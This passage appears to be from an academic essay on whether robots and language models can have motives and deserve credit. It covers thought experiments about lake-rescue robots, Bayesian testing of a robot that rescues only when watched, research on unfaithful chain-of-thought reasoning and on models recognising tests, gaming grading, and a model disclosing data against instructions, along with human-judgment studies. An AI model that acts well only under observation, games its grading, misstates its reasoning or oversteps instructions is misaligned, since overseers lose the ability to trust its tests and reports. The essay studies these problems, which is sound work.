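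Even if the engineers deserve a great deal of praise for a robot's good act, that alone doesn't show that the robot deserves none, because credit isn't a fixed sum to be divided between them. De Marco and Cyr report a suspicion that people excuse manipulated agents partly because they are busy blaming the manipulators. People may likewise overlook the robot's credit because they are busy praising its engineers. When a former pupil saves a life, a swimming teacher deserves some credit, but this doesn't reduce the pupil's own.

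In cases like the beach-ball robot's rescue, nobody deserves praise. The company didn't intend the rescue, and we are supposing that the robot can't earn credit. Purves and colleagues wonder whether people are being inconsistent if they worry when nobody can be blamed for what a machine does, but not when nobody can be praised. They need not be, since without blame a careless company may have no reason to improve. If nobody deserves praise for saving the child, his parents are in much the same position as if he had caught hold of a floating log, glad that he survived but with nobody in particular to thank.

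### A robot built only for profit

A merit gap can also occur when the rescue goes as planned. A designer might build reason-guided robots only because lakeside councils pay well for them, and care about drownings only because they would hurt sales. Like Kant's shopkeeper, she acts from self-interest. Mill and Ross would both say that she does right, whatever they thought of her motive.

The designer's greed doesn't make the robot greedy, because she designed it to respond to danger, not to want money. Johnson holds that a machine's behaviour carries its designer's intentions. If so, the robot's behaviour carries the intention that swimmers should survive, but not her reason for wanting this, which is not part of the design. Similarly, a father may push his son into medicine for the family's income, and the son may become a devoted doctor. On Arpaly's account, the robot might even deserve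 more credit than its designer, because it responds to what makes the rescue right, whereas she acts for the money. If the robot cannot deserve credit, then neither it nor the designer does, though the council that bought it may.

Conversely, a designer who has lost a brother to drowning may choose a score-seeking design because it saves the most people in trials. She acts out of concern for swimmers and deserves credit for the robot, but the robot pursues only its score.

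Profit becomes more worrying once it shapes the design. The designer might teach her robot to save subscribers first, or fit a cheap camera that she knows will miss small children. These choices change what she intends, so even on Mill's view they can make her act wrong. If she ranks subscribers above other swimmers, her greed is also built into the robot as a rule about whom to leave in the water. The robot would keep following that rule even if she regretted it and gave all the money away.

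## What does a motive tell us about the next case, and can it be tested?

A robot that puts subscribers first will save everyone at a lake where everyone subscribes, but its ranking will start to matter when someone who doesn't subscribe falls in. Mill cared about motives for this kind of reason. In his footnote on the tyrant, he wrote that a motive matters to our opinion of the agent especially if it shows a good or bad habitual disposition, "a bent of character" from which useful or hurtful acts are likely to come.

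So a motive is partly evidence about future conduct, though some motives are better evidence than others. If the paid man wanted his fee only to pay a debt due that week, his motive is a poor guide to what he will do next summer, which is presumably why Mill wrote "habitual". A town council choosing a robot has the same interest in motives, because it has to decide whether to leave the robot alone with the swimmers. It can do that without settling how much praise the robot deserves.

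### Useful motives and wrong acts

Mill judged a disposition by the acts it tends to produce. Adams examined a broader theory, which he called motive utilitarianism. It counts every effect of having a motive, including effects that don't come from the acts the motive produces. One pattern of motivation is morally better than another to the extent that it has more utility. On this theory, a morally perfect person would have the most useful desires a human being can have, each in its most useful strength.

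A good motive can lead to wrong acts. Adams imagines Jack, an art lover on his first visit to the cathedral at Chartres. Jack planned to stay for the morning but stays all day, so he will miss his dinner, drive for hours in the dark and have trouble finding a bed. At one point he studies some carvings on the choir screen that he doesn't much enjoy and won't remember well. He knows he would be happier on balance if he skipped them, so an act utilitarian must say he is wrong to study them. But he would only have skipped them if he had cared less about seeing everything and more about maximising utility, and then he would probably have enjoyed the whole cathedral less, so the desire that keeps him at the choir screen does more good than harm.

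Adams considers the reply that Jack does nothing wrong if he once trained himself to be carefree for good utilitarian reasons. Staying at the screen would then be the last part of a right action, just as hitting the ground is the last part of jumping from a burning building. Adams answers that someone who has jumped can't choose not to land, whereas Jack can still walk away. The reply may work better for a robot whose filter has removed every move except those that lead to a rescue. That robot is more like the person who has jumped, and it makes more sense to judge the engineers' decision to install the filter.

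A robot in one of Dargasz's experiments shows the same conflict between a useful disposition and particular acts. In the simulation, one person walks back and forth across the bridge while another wanders along the far shore and eventually falls in. The moral judge has no information about how long a person can stay afloat, so it trained the reason-based robot to put rescue first. In 1,000 test episodes, at least one person ended up in the water 631 times, and the robot made a rescue every time. It also pushed someone off the bridge 44 times, which matches the number of times its two duties conflicted.

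A reward-driven robot in the same world waited for the bridge to clear and still reached the swimmer in time, so the 44 pushes were unnecessary. But Dargasz thinks this robot had probably learned how long people last in that simulation, and that waiting would be a mistake elsewhere. At a lake where people sink quickly, putting rescue first might save many more lives. If so, a motive utilitarian could approve of that priority while an act utilitarian condemned the pushes. Because of how human enjoyment works, Jack can't have his enthusiasm and also leave on time. The robot that pushed people mostly lacked information, and an engineer might remove its conflict by giving it a good estimate of the time available.

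Adams didn't accept motive utilitarianism as the whole truth. He says a general's bloodthirstiness may sometimes do more good than kindness would, even predictably, but we still want to call it the worse motive. Averaging a motive's effects over all the occasions on which anyone might have it gives a more plausible result, but the average depends on how we describe the motive. In his example, a desire to protect one particular man can also be described as a desire to protect one's spouse, a head of government or a betrayer of the public trust. Protecting spouses has very different average effects from protecting people who betray the public trust.

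How we describe a motive also affects what we predict. Dargasz's robot received its reward for rescuing only when nobody remained in the water, and its behaviour suggests that it aims at that state and not at saving anyone in particular. When it knocks someone off the bridge on its way to a swimmer, it pulls that person out first. We could describe its motive as saving people or as emptying the water. Both descriptions fit every rescue it has made, but a robot that aimed to empty the water might also drag out bathers who didn't need rescuing.

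### What a hundred good rescues can prove

An observed rescue is evidence for one motive over another only if the two motives would make the robot behave differently in that situation.

A council thinks its new robot has probably learned to save anyone in danger, but sees a 10% chance that it has learned to rescue people only when somebody is watching. This could happen if its trainers awarded points only for rescues they saw. The council then watches the robot make 100 rescues. Both kinds of robot would have made all of them, so the chance that the council has the bad kind is still 10%.

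Then a hidden camera records the robot saving a swimmer when it had every sign of being alone. A robot that rescues only for an audience might do this 5% of the time, perhaps because it sometimes mistakes an empty beach for a busy one. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the chance that the council has such a robot:

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.005 / 0.905 ≈ 0.6%

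One unwatched rescue therefore reduces the council's doubt far more than any number of watched ones, and it also changes what the council should expect next time.

| What the council has seen | Chance that the robot rescues only when watched | Chance that it makes the next unwatched rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 90.5% |
| 100 watched rescues | 10% | 90.5% |
| One unwatched rescue | 0.6% | 99.5% |
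| One rescue in a test that the bad kind of robot would see through half the time | 5.5% | 94.8% |

The last row shows what happens if the camera is badly hidden. A robot that rescues only for an audience would pass the test 52.5% of the time, because it notices the camera in half the tests and always passes those, and it passes 5% of the rest. The council would need five such tests to learn as much as it did from one rescue that was truly unwatched. Even this assumes that the robot's chance of noticing the camera is independent each time, which would be wrong if it had learned to recognise the lens and so noticed it in all five tests.

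The calculation also depends on the council having thought of the right alternative. For example, a robot that saves people only in daylight would pass a hidden-camera test held at noon. Each suspected motive needs its own test, and no finite number of tests could prove that the robot would always act as a good rescuer would, because the two might still differ in a situation that hasn't been tested.

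### Raising the cost of helping

*Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early test of this kind for artificial agents. It starts with a man who volunteers at a charity, perhaps only to impress a date. Asking him why he does it may not help, since he could lie or not know. We would learn more by sending the date to work somewhere else, or lengthening his shifts, and seeing whether he keeps coming. Animal researchers measure motivation in a similar way. They might make an animal respond 2, 4, 8 and then 16 times for successive rewards, and record where it gives up.

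Mao and colleagues set two conditions for concluding that one agent acts more morally than another:

- its morally relevant behaviour, such as helping, is less sensitive to rising costs;
- it still adjusts to costs when its behaviour is morally neutral.

Without the second condition, anyone using the test would mistake stubbornness for virtue. The volunteer who stays after his date leaves might be someone who never changes his plans.

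Mao and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated orchard with a tall agent and a short one. The tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and digest every kind. The short agent can reach only the shrubs, fails in 70% of its attempts to grasp fruit there, and can digest only yellow fruit. The tall agent can't see which fruit is yellow, so the short one has to show what it needs by trying to pick it. They counted an act of helping when the short agent tried and failed to get a yellow fruit, the tall agent picked it and dropped it, and the short agent ate it.

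Helping takes up the tall agent's time. The researchers made helping a greater disadvantage by separating the red fruit from the yellow fruit with a desert, where the tall agent finds nothing to eat. The desert was 0 to 15 units wide in training, and the tests included new widths of up to 20 units.

The tall agent earned a reward *r* for eating, but the researchers subtracted a penalty whenever it was doing better than its partner:

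r′ = r − β · max(own smoothed reward − partner's smoothed reward, 0)

"Smoothed" means recent meals count for more than old ones. The number β sets how strongly the agent avoids getting ahead. If its smoothed reward is 10 and its partner's is 2, the penalty is 6 when β is 0.75 and 2 when β is 0.25. The agent can reduce the penalty by feeding its partner.

Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents, setting β, the weight each gave its partner, to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. As the desert widened, the first agent consistently helped more than the second, and the third stopped helping altogether once helping required a greater sacrifice. We would expect this order if the test measures how much weight an agent gives its partner. Because the researchers had set the weights themselves, they could check the result against a known answer, which nobody can do with a human volunteer.

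But they didn't run the control on morally neutral behaviour. They say they can't yet conclude anything about the agents' moral cognition, because the agent that helped most may only have been the least flexible. They doubt that their agents would behave differently if the short one disappeared and no one was left to help. With only one agent for each value of β, it is also hard to tell how much of the difference came from chance in training.

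Even if the motive's strength is clear, the formula also leaves doubt about what the motive is. The penalty applies only when the tall agent is better off than its partner. If both were starving equally, the penalty would be zero, and the tall agent would gain nothing by feeding its partner. "Avoids being better off" describes this motive more accurately than "cares about the other agent".

How much an agent will sacrifice is also a poor way to tell two strong motives apart, because a lifeguard paid a large enough fee will swim as far as a devoted one. A more useful test is to remove the fee but leave the danger, then remove the danger but leave the fee. The table applies this test to the three robots at the lake, assuming that each has the information it needs to recognise the situation.

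| Situation | Fixed-rule robot | Score-seeking robot | Reason-guided robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowning swimmer, points available | Goes in | Goes in | Goes in |
| Drowning swimmer, no points | Goes in | Stays ashore | Goes in |
| Training dummy, points available | Goes in | Goes in | Stays ashore |
| Training dummy, no points | Goes in | Stays ashore | Stays ashore |

Ordinary rescues all belong in the first row, where the robots look the same. The score-seeking robot stands out in the second row, but that row alone would be misleading. Many robots were trained with points, and such a robot may keep rescuing people out of something like habit after the points end. Animal researchers treat this persistence as a sign of habit, since purposeful actions stop once the payoff loses its value. In the third row, a robot acting from habit would drag in the dummy too, while one that responds to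 danger would leave it alone.

### Is a reason written in the program a motive?

These experiments can still be useful for a reason-based robot, even though an engineer can read its reasons, because predicting what it will do also requires knowing how those reasons are ranked. In the design by Baum and colleagues, a robot may have learned to rescue people and to wait for anyone on the bridge, while its moral judge has not yet taught it which rule ranks higher. When one person is drowning and another is blocking the bridge, the robot checks whether any next move would serve both obligations. Moving towards the drowning person would begin the rescue but would not count as waiting, so the robot concludes that it can't do both and chooses between them at random. It would therefore choose to wait about half the time, although the reason to rescue was already in its program.

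Baum and colleagues left the evaluation of their design to later work. Dargasz built a version of it with a tool that displays the rules the robot is applying at each step, and used the tool to confirm that the robot had learned both rules and the intended ranking. She argues that this makes the robot's conduct easier to trust. One advantage is what she calls *moral robustness*, meaning that a morally unimportant change in circumstances should not cause a morally important change in behaviour. A reward-driven robot might stop putting rescue first when the chance of drowning at each step rises from 10% to 11%, only because of how its rewards add up. Her robot's rules don't include probabilities, so it has no such threshold. She admits that this is also a weakness, since the chance of arriving in time sometimes ought to affect the decision.

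If a motive is a state defined by what it does inside the agent, there is a good case for calling the written reason a motive. The reason is a rule that, like a language agent's stored goal, combines with other information to produce action. Here it redirects the robot from its delivery to the swimmer.

But the rule's meaning depends on what activates it. In both designs, the simulation labels each state with the morally relevant facts, so the robot doesn't have to detect that someone is drowning. At a real lake, a camera and software would have to supply that label. If the software applied it to anything shaped like a person in the water, the robot would behave like the fixed-rule robot. The rule would still read "if a person is drowning, rescue them", so an engineer who read only the rule would misjudge the robot's motive.

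The parts that carry out the rescue can also have learned something different from what the rule describes. Dargasz warns that rewarding her robot for each rescue would probably have taught it to push people in so that it could rescue them, which is why she rewarded it only for leaving nobody in the water. With the wrong reward, the robot could have had an excellent list of reasons and a rescue routine that endangered people. The written reason would explain why the robot started the routine, but not what the routine was trained to achieve.

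So the written reason is a motive only if the label tracks danger and the routine aims to end that danger, and both have to be tested. Reading the program still helps the engineer decide what to test. For example, a test with dummies would check the label, and a test in which the robot could gain by pushing someone in would check the routine.

### Judging a machine by its moral answers

Language models have no list of reasons that we can read, and much of the evidence about their morality is what they write. In 2000, Colin Allen and colleagues considered a moral version of Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if judges can't tell its moral discussion from a human's. A machine could fail this test by giving better answers than people do, so Allen and colleagues also suggested a comparative version. In that version, judges say which answers are more moral, and the machine passes if it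 does at least as well as the human.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried modified forms of both tests on OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4. They showed 286 US adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, was or wasn't wrong. A student had written one passage in each pair and GPT-4 the other. Before they knew a computer was involved, participants rated GPT-4's reasoning higher on almost every measure, including how virtuous and trustworthy the writer seemed. When the researchers then asked which passages came from a computer, participants did significantly better than chance. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the other, possibly because its noticeably better answers gave it away.

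Critics of the moral Turing test object that it rests on imitation. A machine might pass by deceiving the judges or copying poor human reasoning, and a machine that could do better than people would have to hide it to pass. The critics think designers should instead make the machine's reasoning open to inspection and verify that it reliably leads to the machine's conduct. This objection seems right about motives, since a con man can explain well why robbery is wrong, but his explanation doesn't tell us whether he will rob someone. Dargasz's display of active rules is a small example of the proposed alternative, although her robot shows that the reasoning is only part of what needs verifying.

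*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., 2026) draws a similar line between moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Haas and colleagues think competence matters for predicting what a model will do, which was also Mill's reason for caring about dispositions. Competence in this sense is close to what Arpaly and Markovits require for credit, except that it concerns a general ability rather than a single act.

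The philosopher Joshua May, who co-wrote the paper, describes several obstacles to testing for moral competence in an interview with UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site. The standard moral test questions and experts' answers are probably in models' training data, so researchers need unfamiliar cases. Small changes in format, such as switching a question from multiple-choice to open-ended, can reverse a model's answer. A good test must also separate changes that matter morally from changes that don't. For example, planning a surprise party may make it acceptable to lie to one's spouse, but whether it is Monday or Tuesday makes no difference. May doesn't believe that current systems have moral competence, but he thinks future ones might.

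Researchers disagree about how close the models have come. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticised most tests for pointing out the morally important features in advance and then checking only the verdict. They proposed also testing whether a model can find those features, weigh them, connect them with moral reasons, reach a coherent judgement and notice when it needs more information. Two newer studies reached more favourable conclusions. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) found that leading models can write marking guides for moral cases that include 83–89% of the considerations in guides written by people. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tested whether eight models could pick out the relevant features in 1,000 generated cases.

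These results show that models can identify moral reasons, which a machine without moral competence might not have been able to do. They don't show that the models act for those reasons, just as the paid man's knowledge of the danger doesn't show that he acts because of it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current models don't have moral competence if it includes motivation and concern for others.

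### The same dilemma in different words

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested what models choose to do when they have control of a tool. They avoided deciding which choice was correct and asked only whether each model chose consistently. Their three simulated jobs were:

- monitoring a chemical leak, with orders to wait for legal review before intervening;
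- deciding whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer;
- answering a question about a financial company's data policy, with instructions to send the customer a link instead.

The researchers wrote each dilemma in five ways without changing anything morally relevant. They also raised the stakes in five steps, for example from a contained leak to one that would poison a nature reserve and a nearby school. They tested each of nine models on every combination 100 times.

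For eight of the nine models, rewording at least one of the dilemmas changed how often the model took a given action by more than 50 percentage points. The largest change was 99 points. A rescue robot with this problem might almost always enter the water when its alarm reads "swimmer in distress" and almost never when it reads "bather in trouble".

Such a model seems to lack a bent of character in Mill's sense, at least in that dilemma. But the choices weren't random overall, because as the stakes rose, most models either kept to one choice or moved steadily towards the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, recommended the more expensive plan 96% of the time when the extra cost was trivial, and 2% of the time when it would take half the customer's monthly pension. The model seems to be sensitive to a consideration that matters, whatever produces that sensitivity.

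Libert and colleagues offer two explanations, and their data fit both. A model may have a stable policy that the wording partly obscures, in which case better tests could reveal something like a lasting motive. Or it may have no policy apart from its reactions to particular words. Then there is no lasting motive to find, and a good record under one wording is a poor guide to how the model will act under another. The study also tested nine models on only three scripted dilemmas, and stronger models have since appeared.

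Consistency alone doesn't make a motive good either. In the data-policy dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the details at every level of sensitivity, which earned it a high consistency score. But it kept disclosing them even after the legal team said the internal documents contained errors and the customer asked to read the policy online. Its behavior no longer responded to the facts that made openness useful.

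### Stated reasons and real causes

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning may not reveal their motives, because it may leave out what determined the answer. *MOREBENCH* (2025), a test of moral reasoning that examines how models reach a decision as well as what they decide, calls it only "partially transparent".

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, showed that a model can give a plausible chain of reasons for an answer that had a different cause. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

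Jack Lindsey and colleagues found a similar gap between how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds and how it says it adds. The model added 36 and 59 by estimating the total along one internal path and working out the last digit along another. When they asked how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. It had presumably learned to explain addition from human texts and to do addition in some other way. A rescue robot might likewise have learned from human lifeguards to say "I went in because he was drowning", whether or not the danger influenced its decision.

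People are often wrong about their own motives too, as Mao and colleagues note in the case of the volunteer. But researchers can change a particular internal state in a machine and see whether its behaviour changes, which they can't easily do with the volunteer. If suppressing the robot's representation of danger keeps it ashore, while suppressing its representation of points makes no difference, that is much better evidence about its motive than its own explanation.

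Some developers are trying to give their models good motives. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new version of Claude's constitution, which describes the values and character the company wants its models to have. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good judgement to imposing strict rules, though it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. One reason for this preference is that what a model learns from a narrow rule can carry over to new situations. A model that learns to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't serve the person, might also learn that protecting itself matters more than helping. The constitution is good evidence of what Anthropic wants, but only evidence about the models can show whether training has produced those values.

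That evidence is hard to collect because models sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour. The council with the badly hidden camera had the same problem, and good test results should reassure a developer less if the model could tell it was being tested. In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, the evaluation group METR judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from the company's misaligned models was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. In November, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned in a lecture of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026).

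Such warnings stem partly from the worry that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The equivalent at the lake would be a robot that seeks high scores and has learned to tell when the council is watching. Watching it perform more rescues would not expose it. But if engineers could find the internal signal it uses to detect an audience, they could switch that signal off and stage another emergency. A rescue would then count as evidence about its motive, even if the council were watching.

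## How do people judge the same good act by a human and by a machine?

People who hear that a robot has saved a swimmer judge the rescue from a news report or a short video, and few will ever learn what went on inside the robot. In a typical experiment on such judgements, one group of participants reads that a human did something and another reads that a machine did the same thing. Both groups may then rate whether the act was right, how much credit it earns or what the agent is like, and the answers can differ a good deal.

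### How people praise other people

Experiments on human helpers provide a baseline. In *Which Matters More*, Li, Xiao and Sun (2025) asked 628 people to read six stories about someone helping and say how much praise the helper deserved. In one story, Zhou Yan warns a young man at a ski resort about rubbish on the slope. Some participants read that Zhou Yan thought the man was a beginner in danger, and others that Zhou Yan thought he was a professional who could easily avoid the rubbish. In some versions the warning saved him from a fall, and in others he had never been in danger.

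Participants also rated how intentional the help was and how much good it did. With the other rating held constant, praise rose by 0.51 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in the outcome rating and by 0.44 for the same increase in the intention rating. The figures for the swimming-pool story were almost the same, at 0.52 and 0.45. But when 623 people read stories about harm, intention predicted blame much more strongly than outcome did (0.70 versus 0.26).

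In another study, 266 people imagined they had received the help themselves. The outcome still predicted their praise better than the intention did (0.58 versus 0.36), and the figures for onlookers were almost identical.

An "intention" in these stories is the helper's belief that somebody needs help. The paid rescuer and the dutiful one both believe that, so they would have the same intention under the study's definition. Li and colleagues mention an earlier finding closer to Mill's idea of a motive. Observers praised a donation of 1,000 yuan more than one of 100 yuan, whether or not the donor seemed to be showing off on social media. But all five rescuers at the lake achieve the same outcome, so the outcome is no reason to praise one of them more than another.

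### Intentions for humans, outcomes for machines

*How Humans Judge Machines*, by Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, reports the best-known comparison of reactions to human and machine actions. The comparison drew on more than 80 randomised experiments (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022, *Why people judge humans differently from machines*). It had over 6,000 American participants, half of whom saw only human actions and half only machine actions (Hidalgo, article on vLex). In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, Hidalgo states the result as a principle: "People judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes."

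The principle comes from a statistical model. Participants rate how wrong, how harmful and how intentional an action is, on scales that run from 0 to 1 in the analysis. The model then predicts wrongness (W) from harm (H), intention (I) and the product of the two:

W = a + b₁H + b₂I + b₃(H × I)

The last term lets harm count for more when people see it as intended. Zhang and colleagues estimated the model again with new participants and obtained these equations:

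- for humans, W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226(H × I)
- for machines, W = 0.199 + 0.334H + 0.216I + 0.158(H × I)

Putting the lowest and highest values of harm and intention into the equations gives the following predictions.

| Action | Wrongness if a human does it | Wrongness if a machine does it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless and unintended | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Severe harm by accident | 0.37 | 0.53 |
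| Harmless but fully intended | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Severe harm, fully intended | 0.96 | 0.91 |

People judge a machine more harshly than a human for an accident, but they judge the human slightly more harshly for deliberate harm. In the later data, the predicted wrongness of a machine's severe harm rises from 0.53 to 0.91 when people think the machine intended it, so Hidalgo overstates the case when he writes in Scientific American that intent is irrelevant to how people judge machines.

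These studies measured rightness, and most of the scenarios concern harm, such as an excavator operator digging through a grave, a songwriter plagiarising, or an employer's pay system underpaying women. The model has no term for benefit, so a harmless but pointless act and a brave rescue would both get low scores for wrongness. We therefore can't use it to learn whether people admire a machine's rescue less than a human's.

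Zhang and colleagues also tested whether people would judge a machine more like a human if it seemed more human. They recruited 719 British participants and kept 625 after checking their answers. Each participant read about Alice, who was either a human or one of four machines. The descriptions of the machines differed by a few words, which made each one seem able or unable to plan and act ("agency") and able or unable to feel ("experience"). Participants then judged what Alice did in nine scenarios.

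People judged machines more like humans when the machines appeared to have more agency. For a severe accident, the simplified equations give a wrongness of 0.58 for a machine with little agency and 0.41 for one with a lot, compared with 0.37 for a human. The average gap between the human and machine equations fell from 0.068 to 0.030. Describing the machine as able to feel had no consistent effect.

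This result fits Mill's view of intention and feeling fairly well, because the participants' ratings of wrongness changed when the machine seemed able to plan but not when it seemed able to feel.

### Is the act worse, or only the agent?

Some experimenters have asked separately about the act and the agent. In one experiment in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, 195 people judged a choice made by either a human or an AI. On average, they rated the AI's choice as less moral than the human's (53 against 62), but no less permissible and no more wrong. The word "moral" may have led them to consider who made the choice as well as the choice itself.

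*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* found that people in the United States, Japan and Germany thought a pilot's action about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or a robot, but held the robot less morally responsible. The gap in responsibility ratings was 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany, though the robot's average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), which pools many studies, also found that people hold artificial agents less responsible than humans, and see them as even less capable of intentional action.

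People seem to distinguish, roughly as Ross did, between the thing done and the agent's doing of it, at least when judging bad or difficult acts.

A rescue can also be controversial if the rescuer has to choose whom to save. *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall et al., 2023) reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, on whether to save one innocent victim of an accident or the two people who caused it. Participants thought better of a robot that saved the innocent victim, but when all three were equally innocent or equally guilty, they thought better of one that saved the two. Their judgements of humans and robots differed most when the decision broke a norm. Pulling a lone swimmer out of a lake doesn't break a norm, so we might expect people to find it about equally right whether a human or a robot does it.

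### Rescue robots and courage

In an article for the World Economic Forum (2021), Hidalgo describes a rescue scenario in which an emergency system responds to a tsunami. Some participants read that it evacuated the town and others that the evacuation failed. Those who read about the failure judged the human's action positively and the machine's negatively, and wanted to hire only the human. In slides for ANITI (2022), an AI institute in Toulouse, Hidalgo adds that people take a machine's successes more for granted. A rescue robot might therefore lose more approval than a lifeguard for failing and gain less for succeeding.

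*Why We See Rescue Robots as Helpers, Not Heroes* (Zulkey, 2023) describes experiments by Fangyuan Chen and Szu-chi Huang on how learning about rescue robots affects people's own willingness to help. In the first, participants watched either people or robots clearing up after a mudslide, and could then donate to an unrelated clothing drive. Those who had watched the robots gave fewer items. In the second, participants read stories about either people or robots disinfecting hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic. Those who read about robots felt less encouraged and were less willing to donate to or volunteer for three charitable campaigns.

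In further studies of why this happens, participants thought the robots were less autonomous and less courageous than people and took fewer risks. In an earlier version of the research, *When robots come to our rescue* (2019), Huang and Chen attributed the effect to the robots' lack of autonomy, but in 2023 they identified the lack of courage as a key cause. The two explanations are closely related. Huang thinks we find rescuers inspiring because they could have stayed away and because they might die. Neither is true of a robot that follows an order and cannot drown, and Arpaly's account limits its credit for much the same reason.

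Courage is a trait of character, so these ratings are evidence of how participants judged the agent's worth. The donations are harder to interpret, because someone can think well of a robot and still not want to imitate it. Participants also said that the robots' work made human contributions seem less necessary, which could have reduced giving whatever they thought of the robots. But that explanation fits the clothing drive poorly, since the robots in the film weren't collecting clothes.

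Participants found robots more inspiring when the robots seemed more human and more vulnerable, or when they worked with humans as equal partners and made decisions together. According to Zulkey, Huang also advises designers to consider creating "an illusion of autonomy". The illusion might raise donations, but people would be admiring the robot for a choice it didn't make.

### Whose behaviour was it?

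Gary (2014), in *Adults' Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness*, tested whether people give a robot less credit when somebody else controls it. She showed 80 adults a four-minute video of a humanoid robot called Robovie working with a person on a creative task. Half of them read that Robovie generated its own behaviour, and the other half read that someone was controlling it remotely. The first group saw more agency in Robovie and gave it more credit. Once Gary accounted for how much agency people saw in the robot, the description had no further effect on credit.

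With 240 more participants, Gary separately varied whether Robovie generated its own speech, movements and gaze. Of the three, self-generated speech led people to see more agency in Robovie. In a final study, she interviewed 48 adults about fairness. They were more willing to say that Robovie could be in an unfair situation if it generated its own behaviour, though they also said it could not experience unfairness.

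The credit in these studies was for ideas. Gary asked, for example, whether Robovie's name should appear on an award. The experiments are still relevant to a rescue because participants gave different amounts of credit for the same behaviour depending on where they thought it came from. They would presumably treat a robot controlled by joystick differently from one that acts by itself. But Gary's two descriptions don't distinguish a robot that follows a rule its engineers wrote from one that learned what to do.

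*Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility* (Shepherd, 2014) came closer to a full match. Shepherd asked 179 people to imagine humanoid machines that look, talk and act just like humans. Some were told that the machines feel pain, experience emotions and consciously deliberate, and others were told that they do none of these things. One of the machines, Sal, sees a man leave his wallet behind in a coffee shop and either returns it or steals it.

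Participants rated whether Sal acted of his own free will on a scale from 1 to 6, giving the conscious Sal an average of 4.98 and the nonconscious Sal 2.97. Their ratings of responsibility and of praise or blame followed the same pattern. This was true whether Sal returned the wallet or stole it. So most people seem to think that an agent without consciousness deserves less credit for a good act, even if it behaves exactly like a conscious one.

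This is strong evidence that consciousness matters to people, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the motive. The nonconscious Sal lacks both conscious deliberation and feeling, and either absence could explain the lower ratings. More than a quarter of those who read about him also didn't agree that it made sense to imagine a nonconscious machine behaving just like a human.

Zhang and colleagues found that feeling made no consistent difference, while Shepherd found that consciousness made a large one. This may be partly because Shepherd spelled out what his machines lacked, whereas Zhang and colleagues changed only a few words. Zhang and colleagues also asked how wrong an act was, while Shepherd asked about responsibility and praise. Someone could consistently think that a robot's lack of feeling makes its act no better or worse but prevents it from deserving credit.

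People praise robots in some experiments. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (O'Reilly, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2025) reports seven experiments with short stories in which a human or a robot does something with good or bad consequences. When the stories described the agent's mental states, participants held both humans and robots more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. This is similar to Knobe's finding about good and bad side effects.

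The researchers then removed the mental descriptions and clarified the question about responsibility, and the pattern reversed. For both robots and humans, participants saw more intention behind good consequences than bad ones, and gave more praise for them. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that people assume the best when nothing in the story suggests a guilty mind. If so, a plain report that a robot saved a swimmer may earn it some praise, though perhaps less than a human would get. But the researchers changed the stories and the question together, so it is hard to know how much each change contributed to the reversal.

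People often explain what someone does by that person's character, even when the situation is enough to explain it. Psychologists call this the correspondence bias, and *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?* found it to be stronger for a robot than for a human. Someone who watches a robot save one swimmer may therefore conclude too quickly that the robot is disposed to save people. That would be roughly true of the fixed-rule robot but misleading about the score-seeking robot, which would stay ashore if there were no points to win.

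### The same caring message with a different label

The sender's motive may be much of what a person wants from a message of sympathy. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people received replies about their own emotional situations. AI wrote the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written them. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, when they believed a human had sent them.

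The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. Participants who suspected, unprompted, that a human had used AI to help write a reply also found it less empathic and supportive. Rubin and colleagues measured perceived empathy, not how much credit the sender deserved. But concern for another person is a motive, so these ratings depend at least partly on why people thought the sender wrote.

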